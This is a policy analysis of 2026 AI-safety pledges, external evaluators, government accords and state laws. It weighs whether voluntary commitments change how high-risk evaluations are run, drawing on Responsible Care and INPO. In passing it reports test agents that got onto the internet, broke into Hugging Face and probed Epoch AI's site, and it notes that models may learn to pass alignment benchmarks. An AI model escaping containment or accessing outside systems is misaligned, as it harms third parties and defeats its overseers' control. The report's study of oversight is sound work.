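In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

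The public sentence was therefore defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading. A reader would hardly guess that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two, or that the company was unsure whether the true figure was above or below it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have found this, which illustrates what inside access can add to a company's own disclosures.

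The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but Anthropic might have reached the same decision without it, and its explanation didn't concede METR's point about the July models.

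METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

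METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It said it had been able to freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review outright, but it removed nothing. It could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed a great deal, probably because METR had seen much more sensitive material the second time. If so, deeper access will tend to make evaluators' conclusions better founded but harder for the public to check.

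In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and it's hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks has merely learned to do well on them. Even an evaluator with perfect access would therefore have to rely on judgment.

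Her argument applies much less to the August pledges. An embedded evaluator could use records to settle the factual questions of whether a test had an open internet connection, whether anyone was watching it, and how quickly they stopped it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine security controls on a company's internal agents, including whether agents can get around them. That comes closest to checking containment, but containment is not the main subject of any of OpenAI's four assessments, as announced. METR's planned work on monitoring would cover the related question of whether OpenAI would notice an agent that had got out.

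### The White House Joint Commitment

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the White House Joint Commitment of 29 September. Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says it includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The dates added in December were 31 December for auditors and January for control standards and board reviews.

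The accord's dates make it easier to check than most of the earlier pledges. On 1 January anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, and a company without one will struggle to explain why. No deadline had passed by 5 December, so it is too early to judge the accord.

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" makes the promise easier to keep. An auditor normally checks a company against a written standard, whereas an evaluator investigates a question and reports what it finds. OpenAI already presents its four pilots as fulfilling the White House commitment, a claim Mowshowitz considered plausible. If evaluators count, OpenAI and Anthropic could meet the December deadline with arrangements they announced in October and November.

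The dates are also in a slightly awkward order, because companies are due to have auditors before the control standards are ready. An auditor hired in December might help write a better standard but couldn't yet audit anyone against it. These standards are the part of the commitment most likely to affect how companies run high-risk evaluations, if they cover models being tested. A standard that covered only released products would have had no effect on the July incidents.

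Having an auditor is also some way from having a published finding, as the evaluators' progress suggests.

| Monitor | Promise | At work | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | September | From 12 August | Published on 5 November |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 12 September | Four-month pilot, announced on 16 November | Two public reports planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 12 September | Six weeks from early December | One public report planned |
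| Auditors under the Joint Commitment | 29 September | Due by 31 December | None yet |

METR started work a month before Amodei made his promise and still needed 85 days to produce its November assessments. An auditor that began on 31 December and worked equally fast would publish in late March 2027.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Such support could help with Gyges's objection about authority, since it would make evaluators harder to dismiss.

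### The Paris Call and the American testing framework

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

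The promise of outside testing adds very little to the similarly loose commitment companies made at Seoul in 2024. The alerts are more interesting because they bear directly on the safety of tests. A quick warning about the agents that got online at OpenAI in late May, or about Irregular's open connection, might have led other testers to check their own setups. But an agent that gets online and does no damage may not count as a serious incident, and without a deadline a company could send its alert months later. Google and Meta would also be outside the arrangement, although one of Meta's models was involved in the summer's incidents.

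The American government has its own voluntary framework for testing leading models, including their hacking ability. It stems from a June 2026 executive order that called for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) questions how voluntary this is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for over two weeks, which gives companies good reason to expect trouble if they decline to cooperate.

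This may make the framework more effective than any of the accords, but it is also the hardest to monitor. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details. The public therefore can't tell which tests the framework requires, whether it has rules for containing a model while the government tests its hacking ability, or what would count as a company violating it.

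## Whether pledges change how evaluations are run

An organisation may keep a pledge by doing what it would have done anyway. A pledge changes how evaluations are run only if the organisation would have run them differently without it. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI companies. The evidence consists of a few rough comparisons, the timing of companies' actions, and studies of older industries, where researchers had much better data.

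### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

In July 2026 UK AISI gave test agents an open internet connection. In August it promised to restrict such access, and by October it reported that it had. The July incident prompted both the promise and the change, so the sequence doesn't show that the promise caused the change.

The effect of a pledge is the difference between how an organisation behaves after making it and how it would have behaved over the same period without it. Nobody can observe how the organisation would have behaved without the pledge. A before-and-after comparison uses its earlier behaviour instead, which works only if nothing else changed in the meantime.

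Suppose a company ran 40 of every 100 cyber tests on the open internet, had an accident, made a pledge, and then ran only 5 that way. If the accident alone would have cut the number to 10, the pledge accounts for only 5 of the 35 fewer tests. Simply comparing the numbers before and after would attribute all 35 to the pledge.

AISI would probably have made most of its changes anyway. It stopped the runs within an hour of noticing the problem, a week before it promised anything, and it already used similar network controls in its other evaluations. The promise may still have had smaller effects. Once AISI had publicly listed three changes, it would have been awkward to resume testing after making only one, and the list gave it a reason to report back in October.

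### Few companies to compare

A better method would compare organisations that made a pledge with similar ones that didn't. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher, but the researchers scored only signatories and had no scores from before the pledge. The first seven signatories included most of the leading developers, which may have been testing more already. The researchers wanted companies to disclose whether they had changed anything because of the commitments.

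Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, all but Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed the Seoul commitments. Those two were among the four lowest scorers, but so were two signatories, xAI and Mistral. None of the four had answered the institute's survey. Because only two companies had not signed, and both are Chinese, the grades cannot separate the effect of signing from differences in country or openness.

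A larger count from China is weak evidence of whether pledges change evaluations. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those models had results available by launch. Two of the developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, but the article gives only totals for all nine, so their results can't be compared with the others'. The count also goes back to 2021, years before the commitments, and companies may have run tests without publishing them.

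Pledges with deadlines are also hard to compare with those without. Of the 12 promises from the summer of 2026, the three that were clearly kept had no deadline. The only one with a near-exact date, Anthropic's promise to release a transcript, has no confirmed result. Twelve promises by four organisations are too few to conclude that deadlines are useless.

The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that a pledge changed something. When governments announced the commitments in May 2024, three signatories had a safety framework. By March 2025, 12 did, counting xAI's draft, and at least two of the documents appear to date from February, the month of the Paris summit. No law required a framework by then, and the deadline was tied to the summit, so accidents or competition wouldn't explain the timing.

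But this evidence covers only documents. A company can write a framework in time for a summit without changing its tests, and many of the frameworks were vague enough to allow this.

### What companies do with outside findings

A pledge to test AI models makes people safer only if companies act on what testers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do this. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

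They then classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

A company's action counts as a response only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. For example, fixing a flaw like the universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 would count if the company credited the tester. If the company fixed the flaw quietly, or announced better safeguards without mentioning the tester, the finding would be counted among the 154 without a response.

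So the 86% can't be read as the share of dangers that companies ignored. Companies have reason to keep fixes quiet, since describing one may help attackers. They may also fix some problems before the tester publishes, so the report might never list them as unresolved dangers. Still, companies had documented a response to only 25 significant findings in more than three years, which is a poor record for an industry that cites outside testing as a reason to trust it.

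Governments did little more. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The Belfer Center's figures also leave out most testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% as internal. Companies may respond more readily to problems their own staff find, but outsiders would be even less likely to see those responses.

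### Accidents, customers and governments

The strictest measures of 2026 weren't in any of the summer's pledges. Irregular reportedly cut off internet access for all the models it tested. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, and OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. If organisations go further than they promised after something goes wrong, accidents probably influence containment more than pledges do.

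Testers seem to respond much less to other organisations' accidents than to their own. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and AISI began its own test with open internet access four days later. In October, agents in a Trajectory Labs test probed Epoch AI's website, although several organisations had already published detailed warnings. A pledge could be useful if it led testers to change their setup before they had an accident themselves, but there is no clear case of that happening in 2026.

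Commercial pressure can encourage or discourage safer evaluations. Irregular depends on AI developers for business, so Anthropic's request that its testers adopt safer practices may affect Irregular more than any white paper. A company whose agents break into other people's systems may also lose customers. But competitors can gain when a company is cautious, and OpenAI said its pause had hurt its competitive position.

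Governments can also influence companies without passing a law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in July that the US government was already testing models before it had finished its framework for doing so. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company that submits a model for testing under these conditions might be keeping a pledge, trying to avoid government action, or both.

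Government access mainly affects whether a model gets tested and who tests it. It may even increase the number of high-risk evaluations, since officials want to see what a model can do without its safeguards. It makes testing safer only if the government also has good rules for containment.

### What the laws require

Legal requirements are the strongest alternative explanation for companies' work on safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. After missing two earlier deadlines, xAI published its latest framework on the last day of 2025, just before California's law took effect. This suggests that the law played a part, but the timing could be a coincidence, and xAI had already published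 a different framework in August.

Lehane considers three elements central to the California, New York and Illinois laws: a documented framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits, which Illinois added. OpenAI supported all three laws, so his summary is sympathetic. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give details of the New York and Illinois laws.

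| Rule | Dates | On testing | On the company's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Assess the risks of frontier models and disclose the results | Publish it; fines of up to $1 million for violating it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, by Lehane's account | Publish it; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act |
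| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | As in California, by Lehane's account | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Published in July 2025; the legal duties behind it began that August | Lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment before release | Adopt it, carry it out, and report to the EU's AI Office |

The EU code is unusual because signing it is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are compulsory under the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to comply in some other way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much more specific than the Seoul commitments. Signatories must set tiers of risk and justify them, and confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. They must also record how and why they change the framework, which should make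 it harder to weaken a promise without anyone noticing.

It isn't clear that any of these laws would have prevented the July accidents. They apply to AI developers, but two of the failures happened at a government institute and a testing firm. California requires incident reports within 15 days and New York will require them within 72 hours, but these reports come after the damage. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI was still asking in September for a duty to notify outsiders promptly when a model under development or evaluation gets past their security and accesses or damages their systems. Presumably it didn't think existing law covered the problem well.

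So the laws can explain much of the progress on frameworks and published assessments, but they are a weaker explanation for the changes AISI and Anthropic made to their test environments.

### Chemical plants and Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best measurements of what a voluntary programme does. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required its members to adopt it. The codes didn't specify how much pollution a plant had to cut. Members assessed their own progress every year, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

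Researchers could study the programme because US law required every plant above a certain size to report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size *s* by fitting the curve α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*² separately for each year and part of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.

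The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look successful. But in King and Lenox's main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another model, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. Few companies joined or left during the study, so this second model had little data for estimating the effect, but there was no sign in either model that membership helped.

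Responsible Care may also have led companies that hadn't joined to improve. The rest of the industry improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have drawn attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits. A comparison of AI companies could have the same problem if a pledge by OpenAI put pressure on companies that hadn't signed.

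Companies also choose whether to join, and those that do may differ in ways that affect pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It looks for something that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to help isolate the effect of membership there. This assumes that Dow doesn't transfer its cleaner methods between the two plants.

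Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to comparable plants. That is about four years of typical improvement, since pollution fell by around 4% a year across the sample. The exact figure deserves some caution because the draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee, though it found increases of 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis.

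The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in the programme cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

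A plausible reason for the difference is that a chemical accident destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. A company therefore has more reason to follow good advice on accidents. High-risk evaluations fall in between, because an agent that escapes a test mainly harms outsiders but also embarrasses the tester and can halt its work, as happened at AISI. This gives some hope that shared containment practices will do better than promises about how to act on a dangerous result, which may require a company to delay a profitable model.

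From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification, but this didn't obviously improve the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification could still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect.

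These results are a warning for the AI companies due to have auditors by 31 December. An auditor who confirms that a company has a procedure for high-risk tests may learn little about what the agents did. Checking the network records would be more useful.

### Why peer inspection worked in nuclear power

Defenders of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Claims Journal (2010) describes its reviews as highly critical but private. Chief executives had to attend a meeting to discuss the results, so the head of a badly run plant faced his peers. One chief executive, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he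 always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired ones.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats INPO as a surprising success, and it may well have been. But the evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care, because every utility took part, leaving none for comparison. Rust and Rothwell (1995) also treat Three Mile Island as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in government safety regulation. Reactors could therefore have become safer because of INPO, the regulator, or the fear the accident caused. AISI's improvements are hard to interpret for much the same reason.

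Pressure from a regulator also reinforced INPO's work. The National Academies note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering stricter rules while the industry organised its own groups. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Devanney, who writes about nuclear policy, says a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get, so membership is voluntary mainly in theory.

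Some of these conditions exist in AI. There are few developers at the frontier, and the EU code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. These developers also share a reputation. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which wrote that an industry's reputation can "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". That applies fairly well to AI companies after July 2026.

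The AI industry also lacks other conditions that helped INPO work. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to share their failures, while AI developers compete intensely. No AI company needs a licence or special insurance to run a high-risk test. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and its published material describes nothing like INPO's compulsory inspections. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining even INPO. AI has many more new entrants than nuclear power, and some of them test agents.

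The lack of data is an even bigger obstacle to learning whether AI pledges work. There is no public count of high-risk evaluations, of how many had internet access, or of how often agents went out of scope. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If every tester had to report those three numbers each year, researchers could begin to compare organisations that had made pledges with those that hadn't.

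### The case for pledges

Pledges can give lawmakers a text to start from. In 2023 and 2024 companies promised to test for dangerous capabilities, publish their methods and set risk thresholds. The EU code and the American state laws later required similar measures. This doesn't prove that the pledges influenced the laws, since METR's staff and a few companies had developed the idea of safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. But a legislator could point to documents that 12 companies had already written, which makes it harder to argue that writing one is impractical. Microsoft's December 2026 policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release and recommends that governments build on practices already emerging in industry.

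Pledges also have the advantage of speed. AISI and Anthropic each reported new practices within two months of promising them, whereas Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028. A legislature could hardly have written good rules on agent containment in two months, and an accident can happen while rules are being written.

Pledges also create norms, or at least habits. The G7 countries run a voluntary scheme in which organisations report how they manage the risks of advanced AI. After its first round, Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) concluded that preparing the reports had been valuable inside companies as well as outside. A company describing its testing may discover that nobody is responsible for part of it. The scheme's flexibility attracted a wide range of participants but made the reports hard to compare.

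Critics can measure a company's conduct against its pledges. The British parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro could cite the Seoul commitments. When OpenAI gave outside evaluators limited access in November, reporters could compare it with Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like" access. Employees who want safer tests can presumably do the same with a public promise, though there is little public evidence of this. It's unclear how often such criticism changes what a company does.

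### The case against them

Critics worry that pledges delay binding rules by making them seem unnecessary. There is some evidence of this motive in the chemical industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites Givel, who used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that the Responsible Care programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also describes the programme as a response to the industry's poor public image.

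The evidence that pledges have delayed AI regulation is weaker. Two and a half years passed between the White House commitments and the start of California's law, but nobody can know whether a law would have come sooner without them. OpenAI now says that AI-accelerated research requires "more than voluntary commitments", and Microsoft also wants binding rules. Both may prefer rules they can help to shape, and OpenAI wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Still, companies that were using pledges only to avoid regulation probably wouldn't ask for compulsory testing or audits. The Future of Life Institute, however, found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

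There is better evidence that companies benefit from pledges simply by announcing them. A company gets favourable coverage when it signs, while the work comes later and mostly out of public view. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies became less transparent about their main models between 2024 and 2025, after many of them had promised greater openness at the White House and in Seoul. The pledges may have prevented a steeper decline, but they clearly didn't produce the openness they were meant to.

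King and Lenox also found that firms which polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. They argue that a programme without penalties can act as a smoke screen, because poor performers can join and look much like everyone else. Something similar may have happened on a small scale with the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris deadline, published no framework in time, and faced no penalty. Outsiders noticed because the pledge called for a public document. If it had called for safer test environments, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell these two companies from those that did the work.
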